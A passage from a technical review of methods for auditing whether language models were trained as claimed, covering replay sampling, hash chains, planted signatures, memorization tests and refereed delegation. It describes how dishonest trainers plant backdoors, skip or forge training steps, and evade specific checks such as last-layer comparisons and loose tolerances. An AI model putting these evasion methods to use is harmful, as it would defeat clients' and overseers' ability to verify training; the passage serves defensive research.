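$$0.9^s \le 0.05, \qquad s \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9} = 28.4$$

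and 29 draws are enough. This holds for a run of a thousand steps or a million. A 200-step run needs only 27, because each good step the auditor draws leaves a higher proportion of bad ones.

A single planted step is harder to catch by sampling. The auditor would have to draw 180 of the 200 steps for a 90 percent chance of selecting it. In a run of 10,000 steps, 29 draws would select it about 0.3 percent of the time. One step is enough for a backdoor, because a trainer who controls the machine can write altered weights into the state between two honest steps. Jin and colleagues tested two existing methods that plant backdoors by editing weights directly, changing only four layers of an eight-billion-parameter model. Replaying the affected parts clearly revealed the edits, but the auditor had to select those parts first.

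Sampling therefore limits how much of a run a trainer can fake, but rarely catches a single planted step. Repeated audits help if the provider cheats habitually. If each audit has a 5 percent chance of catching one bad step, a provider that plants one in every job has about an even chance of being caught within 14 audited jobs, and a 95 percent chance within 59. A saboteur targeting only one client faces only one such audit. The formula also assumes that the auditor actually replays the steps it draws.

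### One wrong step and many correct successors

A trainer who edits the weights at step 7 and then continues honestly delivers a model with a backdoor. But $k$ is still 1 because, as with the skipped update in the ten-step run, each later step follows correctly from a corrupted state.

Lim and Yong point out that when a language model's output is checked, a fake value inserted between two honest pieces of computation makes both fail the check, because the earlier piece should not have produced it and the later piece did not start from it. To make only one fail, the cheat has to recompute everything after the fake value. A saboteur in a training run has to do that computation anyway to finish the run.

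Replaying from checkpoints partly makes up for this. With a checkpoint every five steps, an auditor who draws step 8, 9 or 10 also reruns step 7. For their set of five skipped updates in a 200-step run, Xia and colleagues calculate that this raises the chance of detection with ten draws from 22.83 to 55 percent.

The auditor has to see every step from the checkpoint to the step being checked. In a small test with a forged update at step 7, an early version of Xia and colleagues' verifier accepted forged evidence for steps 8 and 10 because it did not require the earlier steps back to the checkpoint. A corrected version rejected the same evidence.

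### Choosing steps by what the trainer reports

An auditor might do better than drawing uniformly by looking first at the suspicious steps. ReplayAudit uses two numbers that the trainer reports for every step: the change in loss since the previous step, $d_i$, and the size of the weight update, $u_i$. The suspicion score is

$$a_i = \frac{|d_i - m_d|}{b_d} + \frac{|u_i - m_u|}{b_u}$$

where $m$ is the median over the run and $b$ measures the typical distance from it. The 15 percent of steps with the highest scores get 80 percent of the draws. The rest of the draws come at random from all the steps not yet selected, so a trainer cannot predict every check as the forger could in Proof-of-Learning. The score decides only where the auditor looks, and a step fails only if its replay disagrees with the record.

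Xia and colleagues used 100-step runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model to measure the effect on audit time. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many draws would give at least a 90 percent chance of selecting a bad step, then timed an audit of an honest run with that many draws.

| Cheat in the 100-step run | Bad steps in the top 15% | Draws, uniform | Draws, by score | Median audit time | Change |
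|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate ×4 at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s to 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate ×4 at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s to 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s to 365 s | +38% |

A larger learning rate produces a larger update, which stands out. The skipped updates did not rank high, perhaps because a recorded update of zero is close to the small updates that a decaying learning rate produces late in a run. The auditor therefore used most of the draws on unaltered steps. Larger tests on a seven-billion-parameter model had similar results. Over three runs of 200 steps, the top-ranked 15 percent of steps contained 9 of 15 learning-rate changes but only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

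The savings would be hard to reproduce in practice. Xia and colleagues set the number of draws knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor would not know. The trainer also reports the values that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values at the bad steps with smooth, ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps ranked in the top 15 percent, and the auditor needed 92 draws, compared with 74 under uniform sampling.

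These runs are also too short for sampling to save much work. The verifier handles each selected step separately and often repeats the same stretch, so when Xia and colleagues had it check all 100 steps, it replayed 395. At that rate, 37 uniform draws would require replaying about 146 steps, more than rerunning the whole job in order. Sampling is worthwhile on longer jobs. With checkpoints still every five steps, 29 draws from a 100,000-step run would require replaying only about 115 steps.

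### ReplayAudit on a seven-billion-parameter model

The most complete test of ReplayAudit used a 100-step fine-tuning run of Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model. Xia and colleagues planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. After the seal, the random draw selected steps 1, 5, 6, 7, 10, 11, 34, 35, 51 and 74. The first seven steps passed. At step 35 the trainer had recorded an update size of zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run and stopped.

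The auditor never reached step 51, but separate replays of steps 19 and 51 failed, as they should. Training took 363 seconds and the audit 145, including the time to load the model. This shows that the procedure works on a real model, but a single random draw doesn't establish how often it would catch such cheats.

ReplayAudit accepts only identical bits, so the trainer must use deterministic software for the whole run. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the complete recording system added 13 percent to training time with texts of 512 tokens, 26 percent with 1,024 and 50 percent with 2,048. Almost all of this came from the deterministic arithmetic. Hashing the states and saving the records added less than 1 percent. The provider bears the slowdown on every job a client might audit, however few steps the auditor replays.

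### Fabricated runs that look honest

*SciCheck* adds a statistical test to the replays. The auditor trains a reference model on part of the data and records about fifteen statistics per batch, such as the loss and the spread of the gradients. The auditor then trains a neural network on these statistics and uses it to check whether the ones the scientist submits look like those of honest training. The auditor also replays ten random segments of 50 steps each.

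The team tested this on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In the fabricated runs, the scientist trained honestly for a while and then stopped. To fill the gap, the scientist copied the statistics from the last honest epoch, added a little noise, and committed the last real checkpoint again for every skipped step.

The team tried three statistical detectors, the judge and two standard methods for finding outliers, and none could reliably distinguish these runs from honest ones. Given one fabricated and one honest run, each detector scored the fabricated one as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Statistical detection worked against some other attacks. On two of the networks, the judge scored runs with poisoned labels as more suspicious than honest runs at least 98 percent of the time.

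Replay caught what the statistics missed, at roughly the rate that the sampling formula predicts.

| Share of the run fabricated | Predicted to pass ten replays, at most | Measured to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31 to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2 to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49 percent comes from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, the ten draws included no fabricated segment, so most of the excess seems to be due to chance.

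The remaining run passed because of the tolerance. *SciCheck* measures the error of a segment as

$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w'\|}{\|\hat{w} - w\|}$$

where $w$ is the starting weights, $w'$ the recorded final weights and $\hat{w}$ the weights that the replay reaches. A segment that never moved has $w' = w$ and therefore an error of 1. In the run that passed, the auditor drew the segment in which training had stopped, after 35 of its 50 steps. The error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

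Tolerances for this classifier ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, because its calculations did not reproduce exactly on a GPU. A tolerance of 0.65 is so loose that a trainer who knew it could perhaps skip the last 15 steps of every segment, pass all ten replays and save 30 percent of the computing. The team did not test forgers who adapt to the check in this way.

The replays took under 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model once, mostly because of the reference run. The replays alone were as accurate as the full system on two of the networks. They were slightly more accurate on the image classifier, because the statistical check wrongly rejected some honest runs. The statistical check therefore added little against these attacks, although it could still help an auditor without access to checkpoints.

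### Draws that reveal when checking has ended

Checkpoints take up a lot of space, so the *SciCheck* protocol lets the scientist delete most of them during the run. At the end of each epoch, the scientist commits that epoch's checkpoints to a public ledger. Fresh randomness then selects which of the epoch's segments the auditor will check, and the scientist deletes the checkpoints for the rest. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

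*SciCheck* acknowledges that this leaks information. There are always ten draws, so once the tenth has appeared, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it safely. With ten draws spread at random, the last one falls on average ten elevenths of the way through. In a run of 25 epochs, that leaves about two epochs the scientist can skip without risk. The formula in the table holds only if the scientist commits to the whole run before seeing any draw. The paper's experiments did not test this weakness, because the segments were drawn in advance and the forger did not look at them.

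One solution is to keep every checkpoint until the end. The team also suggest deciding separately whether to check each segment, with the same probability for each, so that earlier draws reveal nothing about later ones. The number of checks then varies, and an auditor might make none. Karamuk and colleagues give an example with 100 items, half of them bad, and a selection rate of 1 percent. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one half the time. Deciding independently for each item finds at least one only 39.5 percent of the time, because this method often selects nothing.

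### Segments that belong to another model

The other gap *SciCheck* acknowledges is that its protocol does not require the segments to form one continuous run ending at the submitted model. A scientist could train one model honestly, commit its segments, and submit a different model. Every replay would pass, however many segments the auditor drew, because all the committed segments are genuine.

The auditor can prevent this by checking that the final weights of each segment have the same hash as the starting weights of the next, and that the last hash matches the submitted model. These checks need no replay, so the auditor can check every link in the run. They use the hash of the state before and after each step, a link to the previous record and the hash of the final weights, all of which ReplayAudit already records.

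With the links in place, a scientist who wants to submit another model has to include at least one false segment that jumps from one run to the other. If there is only one, an auditor who draws ten segments would select it just 1.5 to 12 percent of the time, depending on the length of the run. But an auditor who also replays the largest changes, as in Proof-of-Learning, should find it.

### Auditing a model that the client may not see

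ReplayAudit would not suit a company that fine-tunes a proprietary model through a provider's website, because the provider will not show the company the weights. AFTUNE runs the replays in an enclave on the provider's side. The enclave reads the weights, does the calculation and sends the company only a pass or fail result.

A large model does not fit in the enclave, which had 16 gigabytes of memory in Jin and colleagues' tests. They therefore divide the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. At every step, the provider saves the values that pass between groups of layers. It also saves the weights and optimizer values between one group of steps and the next.

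Suppose the client selects layers 5 to 8 for steps 17 to 24. The enclave loads the weights of those four layers from before step 17 and checks their hashes. For each step, it runs the recorded output of layer 4 through the four layers and compares the result with the recorded input of layer 9. It then uses the recorded gradients from layer 9 to compute the gradients for the four layers and update their weights. After step 24, it compares the updated weights with the record.

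The enclave accepts a block's recorded inputs without checking them. Replaying the neighbouring blocks checks those inputs, so replaying every block would check the entire run. The verdict also depends on the enclave being trustworthy, since a host that can forge attestations could presumably forge the verdict.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, another openly available language model, on 2,048 examples, with blocks of four layers and eight steps. Recording increased the training time from 63 to 76 seconds and took 146 gigabytes of storage. Each block took 48 seconds to check, and the checks can run in parallel on ordinary processors while the GPUs do other work. At the same rate of storage, the provider would have to keep about 21 terabytes for the client who ordered three epochs over 100,000 samples. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce this somewhat, but the provider would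 then need deterministic arithmetic to reconstruct the missing ones exactly.

The client can target its checks at a particular threat. Poisoned examples enter through the first layers, so a client looking for them can replay only the blocks that receive the data. Jin and colleagues consider a provider that poisons a tenth of the examples and packs them into as few batches as possible, which corrupts only two blocks. Checking 20 percent of all blocks at random detects this 36 percent of the time. Half as many checks, all on input blocks, detect it 98 percent of the time. That seems to require replaying most of the 16 input blocks, because checking just two would detect the poison only about a quarter of the time.

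A client who checks only the input blocks should wait until training has finished before checking them. If the provider learned during the run that only those blocks were checked, it could tamper with later layers instead.

AFTUNE's tolerance lets it compare results from a GPU with results from the enclave's ordinary processor, but leaves it open to Xia and colleagues' objection that small shifts can add up. Jin and colleagues found that an attacker would have to change the weights by orders of magnitude more than the normal numerical error to plant a backdoor. This is good evidence that the tolerance would not hide the change if a provider made it all at once. A provider might still plant a backdoor by making a tiny change in each of thousands of blocks, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

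### Whether commitments prove that training took place

Jin and colleagues make a stronger claim about providers that cut epochs or return the untouched base model. They write that "the existence of commitments already proves that training occurred" and that replaying a few random blocks is enough to detect such cheating. Elsewhere they argue that a provider would have to invent hashes for blocks it never computed, and that comparing hashes would expose this.

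The other two systems provide counterexamples. The forger in *SciCheck* committed the same checkpoint as the start and end of each skipped segment. The hashes were valid, and nearly half of one network's runs passed ten replays with a tenth of the training missing. Xia and colleagues sealed a 20-step run of a tiny model with an invented update at step 7. A value from drand selected steps 6, 7 and 13, and the auditor found the forgery only when it reran step 7.

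Under AFTUNE, a forger also has to supply the values that pass between layers. The forger can copy these from an earlier step or fill them with random numbers, hash them, and later show the enclave the same values, so the hashes will match. The forgery fails only if the client selects that block, because the enclave then recomputes it and gets different values.

The detection rates that Jin and colleagues calculate support this reading. A client who replays 5 percent of the blocks has an 87.3 percent chance of catching a provider that skips a quarter of the steps, and a 99.3 percent chance of catching one that skips half. If the hashes alone exposed skipped training, both figures would be 100 percent without any replay. Their practical advice is still sound, since a few random replays catch a provider that skips a large part of the job. A client who collects the hashes but never orders a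 replay has a record that the provider cannot change later, but no evidence that any training took place.

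## Trainers who hide the data they used or ignore the data they were given

A provider can cheat by ignoring the client's data, for example by returning the base model unchanged, or by training on all of it and adding examples of its own, like the employee with the backdoor. To rule out the first cheat, the client needs evidence that the model learned from particular examples, which a few queries to the finished model can provide. Ruling out the second is much harder, because it requires evidence that the model learned from nothing else.

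### Planting marked examples

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024) describes vTune, which can test for the first cheat even if the provider never reveals the weights. The client has a language model write two unusual phrases that suit the dataset, a trigger and a signature. The client then copies a few of its examples, usually 0.5 percent of the dataset, adds the trigger to the end of each copied question and the signature to the start of each answer, and shuffles the copies into the data. A model trained on them should begin its answer with the signature whenever a question ends with the trigger, so the client has planted a harmless backdoor in its own model.

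A provider that skipped the training would have to guess the signature. The test assumes a well-informed cheat, who knows which language model wrote the phrases, what prompt the client gave it and how long the signature is, and who always answers with the likeliest signature. Call the chance that this guess is right $q$. If the client asks $N$ marked questions and requires at least $m$ signatures, the provider passes with probability

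$$p = \sum_{j=m}^{N} \binom{N}{j} q^j (1-q)^{N-j}$$

For a dataset of 10,000 recipes with 50 marked examples, five signatures were enough to pass. Zhang, Pal and colleagues report $p \approx 2 \times 10^{-45}$, which corresponds to $q \approx 6 \times 10^{-11}$.

All 50 questions share one signature, so a provider that guesses it correctly once passes every time. The chance of passing is therefore $q$, and the formula is wrong to treat the questions as 50 separate guesses. $q$ is itself an estimate, because it comes from the likeliest of 1,600 sampled signatures and there may be a likelier one. But at six in a hundred billion, $q$ is so small that even if the estimate is much too low, it is safe to conclude that an untrained model would fail.

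Models trained honestly passed the test easily. Zhang, Pal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, two openly available language models, on seven datasets. In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset, the model gave the signature for at least 88 percent of the marked questions. The lowest rate, for Llama on summaries of Japanese news, was 36 percent, still well above the 10 percent required. The marked examples made little difference to performance on ordinary tasks. Both models that the team ordered from OpenAI's fine-tuning service also passed, giving the signature for every marked question.

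Zhang, Pal and colleagues conclude from this that OpenAI was performing the service as stated, which is more than the evidence shows. They had ordered three passes over the data. In their own experiments on four of the seven datasets, one pass was enough to plant the signature reliably, so the test would probably not have caught a provider that ran one pass and billed for three. They acknowledge that the test cannot confirm the number of passes. It also cannot distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

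The test is also weak against a provider that uses only part of the data. Zhang, Pal and colleagues calculate that if the client requires half of 50 signatures, the provider must train on about half of 10,000 examples to have an even chance of passing. This assumes that the provider must include 25 marked examples to produce 25 signatures. But the marked examples all train the model to do the same thing, and in another of their experiments five were enough, even among 100,000 ordinary examples. A random fifth of the data would contain at least five of the 50 marked examples 98 percent of the time.

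A provider that found the marked examples could train on those alone. GPT-4o, asked to look for unusual or repeating patterns, found the marked examples only in a dataset of 100 examples, ten of them marked. Searching for repeated phrases worked better. A search for ten-word phrases found part of the signature within the top 0.5 percent of the recipes, and did the same for a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. In three other datasets, the provider would have had to include 21 to 49 percent of the examples. Trying several phrase lengths takes little computing, though Zhang, Pal and colleagues consider the search unreliable because the provider does not know the length of the phrase. Clients could make the search harder by using several signatures and varying their wording.

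vTune reliably catches a provider that did no training on the client's data, but little else. Its evidence of this is unusually good because the client chose the signature at random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) explains why the randomness matters. An author who finds that a model predicts their article well can't tell how well it would have done without training on the article, because it may have trained on similar ones. The author can avoid this problem by adding a random nine-digit number to the article before publishing it. A model that wasn't trained on the number is no more likely to favour it than any other. If the author picks the number at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$, the chance that it ranks among the model's top $k$ by luck is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$, which is one in a billion for first place.

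### Memorization as evidence of declared data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of establishing what the whole training set was. It is meant for customers and also for regulators, such as a government that wants to know whether a developer trained a model on texts about hacking. The trainer gives the auditor the data in training order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints, much as in Proof-of-Learning. But the auditor must reject a false dataset even if forging it took more computation than honest training.

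Their main contribution was a way to check every checkpoint without replaying the steps between them. Language models briefly overfit to whatever they have just read. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out text} - \text{loss on } d$$

and look at how much $M$ rises from one checkpoint to the next. With honest data, the rise is largest at the checkpoint that comes right after $d$ in the declared order. They found this pattern in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and it grew clearer in larger models, up to a billion parameters. Testing 1 percent of the examples was enough, which took about 1.3 percent of the computing used for training.

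The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much declared data a trainer skipped. The threshold is the level of $M$'s rise that 10 percent of held-out texts fall below. If 1 percent of an honest stretch's examples fall below it, skipping half the examples would raise that share to about 5.5 percent, because the skipped half behaves like held-out text. Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives an upper limit of 55 percent skipped. In tests with 5, 50 and 95 percent of a stretch missing, this estimate consistently distinguished the altered stretches from honest ones.

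To stop forgers from designing data to fit a finished model, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing one character in one example changes both, so the memorization pattern no longer matches the declared order. The forger also cannot craft examples for a particular point in training, as in the attack with altered images, because it must fix the data before it knows the weights at that point.

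They then simulated four attacks on GPT-2.

- *Gluing* joins two training runs, as in the tests of Proof-of-Learning. Besides the jump in the weights, the auditor can see that the later model has no memory of the data from before the join.
- *Interpolation* replaces the jump with invented checkpoints, which fail because they never memorized the data assigned to them.
- *Subtraction* leaves out declared examples, and the estimate above exposes it.
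- *Addition* trains on undeclared examples as well, and the memorization test did not notice it at all.

The auditor picks a declared example and measures whether the model learned it. A model trained on 1,000 declared examples and ten secret ones has learned all 1,000, so it passes the test on every declared example. To find the other ten, the auditor would have to know what they contain. Newer statistical methods are also better at showing that data was used in training than that it was left out. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), for example, uses evidence of the order of the training data to link a model, or text it generated, to a known training run.

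When Choi and colleagues added 50 percent more text of the same kind to one stretch of training, or 5 percent computer code, the weights moved further than usual, and replaying the stretch confirmed the cheat. A trainer could suppress that signal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, though the subtraction test might then catch it. The method missed small additions within a few stretches, so it could not detect a planted backdoor or a few copyrighted books. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their proposal "a toolkit of heuristic approaches", not a proven protocol.

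### Checking the last layers after every step

An auditor who follows the training live can catch smaller additions. In *PoTS*, Seddik and colleagues have the trainer report each step's batch, settings and new weights. The auditor starts from the same old weights and runs the declared batch through the model, but computes the update only for the last layer or layers. The auditor rejects the step if the trainer's new weights for those layers differ too much from its own. This check took as little as a third of the time of a full training step.

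In the main experiments, the trainer tried to make four small models refuse legitimate requests that contained a trigger. The trainer poisoned part of one batch and declared a clean batch in its place.

| Model | Refusals with trigger, 10% of batch poisoned | Refusals with trigger, 25% poisoned | Poisoned share that clearly shifted the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 56% | 88% | 50% |
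| Falcon 3, 1B | 43% | 70% | about 10% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 16% | 69% | about 10% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 25% | 84% | about 10% |

For three of the models, the check detected poisoning at a level where the backdoor was still unreliable. For Llama, an auditor who looked only at the last layer would have missed a backdoor that worked 88 percent of the time, but including a few more layers improved detection. When the trainer secretly ran three extra poisoned steps, the distance between the two versions more than tripled, so hidden steps were easier to spot than examples hidden within a step. The experiments measured only these distances and don't establish how often a fixed threshold would reject an honest trainer.

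A trainer could evade a check of only the last layers by computing two updates, one from the clean batch and one from the poisoned batch, and using the clean one for the last layers and the poisoned one for the rest. The checked layers would match perfectly. Seddik and colleagues did not test this obvious evasion. It is uncertain whether the backdoor would survive it, but Jin and colleagues planted theirs by editing just four layers. The last-layer check also needs identical hardware on both sides, and it works poorly with LoRA, which leaves the last layer unchanged.

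### A record of every update

*Training Witnesses*, by Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma (September 2026), aims to answer two kinds of question about a finished run: whether the trainer used a given passage, such as a question from a public test (an *inclusion query*), and whether the trainer left it out (an *exclusion query*). The reliability of an answer to an exclusion query depends on how complete the training record is, since a passage may be missing because the trainer hid it.

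Trainers have a reason to forge such answers. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) showed that a model's owner can forge a training log that omits a chosen record by replacing the batches that contained it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the replacement batches did not reproduce the original gradients closely enough, so an auditor could easily detect the forgery. This is reassuring only about known attacks, and a log made during training leaves a forger much less freedom than one produced afterwards.

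At each update, Liu and Sharma's system does the following.

1. It hashes the batch twice, once as a whole and once for every run of $L$ consecutive tokens, so that anyone can later search for a passage.
2. It records a compact summary of the weights before and after the update, and a hash of the optimizer's state.
3. It derives a random number from these entries and, with a probability of 1 percent, repeats the update and compares the results.
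4. It adds the entries to a hash chain and signs them with a key that it uses only once.

Searching by hash finds only exact passages of at least $L$ tokens. If a trainer paraphrased the test questions, the search would find no match, and an exclusion query would correctly show that the original wording was absent. The system also measures the size of the compiled update program, because a trainer could otherwise hide a dataset inside the code. It does not assess whether declared data is harmful.

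The summary of the weights is a projection. The system multiplies each row of $n$ weights by a fixed random matrix with $l$ columns, where $l$ is much smaller than $n$, and hashes the $l$ numbers that result. Suppose a row has three weights, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the projection keeps one number,

$$\frac{2a + 3b + 6c}{7}$$

Changing any single weight changes this number. To hide a change, the trainer must alter at least two weights so that the effects cancel, for example by adding 3 to $a$ and subtracting 2 from $b$. In general, Liu and Sharma prove that a change to a row that leaves all $l$ numbers the same must alter at least $l + 1$ weights.

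How an auditor can detect the change depends on when the trainer makes it. If the trainer edits the weights between two updates, the summary after the first should differ from the summary before the second, which reveals the edit without any replay. If it trains on a hidden batch during an update, both summaries accurately describe the altered run and match those of the adjacent updates, so only a replay on the declared batch reveals the change. Ordinary training on hidden data alters a huge number of weights and the optimizer's averages, so replaying that step on the declared batch should almost always produce a different summary.

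A replay compares the projections, the full optimizer state and one weight picked at random. If the trainer designs a change that leaves the optimizer state alone and is invisible to the projection, only the comparison of that single weight can detect it. With 1 percent of steps replayed, the chance of detection per step is 0.5 percent if the change affects half the weights, and practically zero if it affects only $l + 1$ weights out of two billion. The formal guarantee is therefore very weak against the best possible cheat. The argument that such a cheat would achieve little relies on experiments, in which the structured random changes that the projection missed hardly altered the model's output.

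### Overhead and attacks

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, the system took at most 1.19 times the usual running time and 1.11 times the memory. It keeps the overhead down by copying data while the GPUs wait for each other.

With 1 percent of updates replayed, the system detected substituted, added and removed text almost every time at the rates that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. Choi and colleagues' test, which Liu and Sharma ran for comparison, could not reliably detect the additions. But the attacks were spread evenly over the training run. When 1 percent of updates are checked at random, a trainer who poisons 300 updates has a 95 percent chance of being caught, while one who concentrates the poisoned data in three updates has a 3 percent chance.

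Another test gave the attacker the projection matrix, which is public. The attacker started from an honestly trained model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its output on chosen texts while preserving both its normal behaviour and its projection. The projection exposed every attempt. This included attempts that moved the weights only in directions that would leave the projection unchanged in exact arithmetic, so rounding may have helped the defender. This attack would fail anyway, because the record also contains an ordinary hash of each released checkpoint.

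Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid record for a model with undeclared training data. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as minimal testing and do not claim it is a security audit.

### If the obfuscated program breaks

All the replays run on the trainer's own machine. The auditor never repeats a step and has to trust that the program making the record really replayed the training. In the proof of security, that program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces cryptographic evidence that the right code was executed. Doing this at every update would be far too slow in practice, so the working system uses an obfuscated program instead. This program contains secret keys, and its code is scrambled so that the trainer, who can inspect and run it, supposedly cannot extract the keys or change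 what the program does.

Designers of such programs have a poor record. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) reports that in a 2021 contest to hide a signing key in a program, attackers broke every entry within two days. In the next edition, the leading attackers made 46 breaks, according to the contest's website (WhibOx, 2024). Those contests published source code and invited attacks, so they don't directly measure the strength of Liu and Sharma's program. But a trainer with a valuable model has more to gain than the contest's top prize of $600.

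The trainer might not need the key. In *code lifting*, an attacker runs the intact program elsewhere and feeds it inputs that suit the forgery. Liu and Sharma assume that this is impossible too. Their program also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and they call their protection against tampering there "best-effort".

If the assumption fails and the trainer controls the program, all the protections fail together. The trainer can list clean batches, compute projections for weights that never existed, choose which updates to replay and sign a statement that every replay passed. The record would look perfect, and inclusion and exclusion queries would return whatever the trainer wanted. Using each signing key only once would not help, because the keys are derived from a permanent key in the program. Extracting that key could also make it possible to forge records for other runs.

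An auditor could not repair the damage from the record alone, because hashes and projections are not enough to restart training. A client worried about this should also have the trainer save some full checkpoints, commit to them during the run, and let someone else replay a few stretches of training on another machine.

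## Settling disputes when at least one party trained honestly

Replaying a few stretches of a run will usually miss a single planted step. Repeating the whole run will detect any planted change that survives to the end, because the final weights will differ. A client without hardware can pay two providers for the same job and compare hashes of the two finished models. If the hashes differ, at least one provider trained incorrectly, and the client has to find out which.

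Canetti, Riva and Rothblum solved this problem for computation in general. In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), a client with little computing power gives the same job to several servers and gets the right answer as long as at least one of them is honest. A majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The client, or someone on its behalf, acts as the *referee* and decides between the servers without repeating their work.

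### A dispute over eight steps

Suppose providers A and B each train for eight steps from an agreed $S_0$. Each hashes its states $S_1$ to $S_8$, builds a Merkle tree over them and gives the referee the root. A trains honestly, but B plants a backdoor at step 6 and trains correctly afterwards, so B's last three states differ from A's. The roots differ too, but the referee can't yet tell which provider is honest.

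1. The referee asks both providers for the two hashes just below the root. The hashes covering $S_1$ to $S_4$ match, so the first disagreement is somewhere in $S_5$ to $S_8$.
2. The referee asks for the next two hashes on that side. The ones covering $S_5$ and $S_6$ differ.
3. The referee asks for the hashes of $S_5$ and $S_6$ themselves. The providers agree on $S_5$ and disagree on $S_6$.

The referee now loads $S_5$, runs step 6 on the agreed batch and hashes the result, which matches A's $S_6$. B loses.

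This works even though the referee trusts neither provider. An honest provider's states are all correct, so any state both providers agree on is correct, and running the next step correctly from it must give the honest provider's next state. Either provider can supply $S_5$, because the referee can check it against the agreed hash. B cannot change the states it claimed partway through the dispute, because each pair of hashes it reveals must produce the hash it gave in the previous round.

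Each round halves the number of states where the first disagreement could be. After $r$ rounds, $N/2^r$ of the $N$ states remain, and the search ends when one is left:

$$\frac{N}{2^r} = 1, \qquad r = \log_2 N$$

Finding the disputed step takes three rounds for a job of eight steps and 14 for a job of 10,000. The referee compares a few hashes in each round and then runs one step at the end, which is $1/N$ of a job with $N$ steps. The search always finds a bad step, even if there is only one, whereas a random sample can miss it. It needs only a collision-resistant hash function, as *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) showed for a protocol with logarithmically many rounds. However, somebody has to do the whole job a second time.

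### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

A weak referee may be unable to run even one training step. A checkpoint of a large language model takes up many gigabytes, and running a step needs more memory than that. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) therefore continues the search inside the step.

A step is a series of operations, mostly matrix multiplications, that compute the model's output, then the gradients, then the new weights. Each trainer lists these operations in a fixed order, with hashes of each one's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first entry where the two lists differ. If the trainers name different operations, the referee looks up which one the client's model calls for. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation they agreed on. The referee has to calculate something only if the trainers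 agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and then it runs only that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

They also replace the binary search over steps with fewer, larger rounds. Hashing the weights and optimizer values of a model with eight billion parameters took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, which is a lot to add to every step. Their trainers might save only 20 checkpoints during the run. If a dispute arises, both rerun the disputed twentieth, hash 20 points within it, and repeat. A run of 8,000 steps then takes three rounds, because $20^3 = 8{,}000$, where a binary search would take 13. The trainers repeat

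$$\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20^2} + \frac{1}{20^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{19}$$

of the run, or about 5 percent. With 100 checkpoints they would repeat only 1 percent, but the weights alone would fill a few terabytes.

### Honest runs have to match exactly

Suppose A and B are both honest but use GPUs that round differently. After step 1, their weights differ in the last digit, so their hashes are completely different. The search identifies step 1 as the first disagreement, and the referee rules against one honest provider, or against both if its own chip gives a third answer.

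Comparing the weights themselves within a tolerance doesn't help, because rounding differences grow too large over a full training run, as Jia and colleagues found. Refereed delegation therefore needs honest trainers to produce identical bits, and researchers have tried several ways to ensure this.

### Sharing the rounding decisions

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) have both parties calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer. Results from different GPUs first differ in the last digits, so rounding usually removes the differences.

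Rounding fails to make two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to two decimals and the trainer gets 0.12499 where the auditor gets 0.12501, they end up with 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too. But copying the trainer's direction can also create a mismatch. If the trainer gets 0.12001 and the auditor 0.11999, both round to 0.12, but in opposite directions, and an auditor who copied "down" would get 0.11. So the trainer records a direction only when its result is far enough from the rounded value.

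The method gave identical models on every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU when it used 64-bit calculations rounded to 32 bits. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and on GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, slightly longer than the trainer.

The main drawback is the size of the records. For ResNet-50, the compressed records took 96 megabytes per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full run of 100 epochs. Almost all of this data is unnecessary, because the auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step. With rounding to fewer digits, the auditor needed no corrections, but nobody can yet reliably predict which records are safe to leave out.

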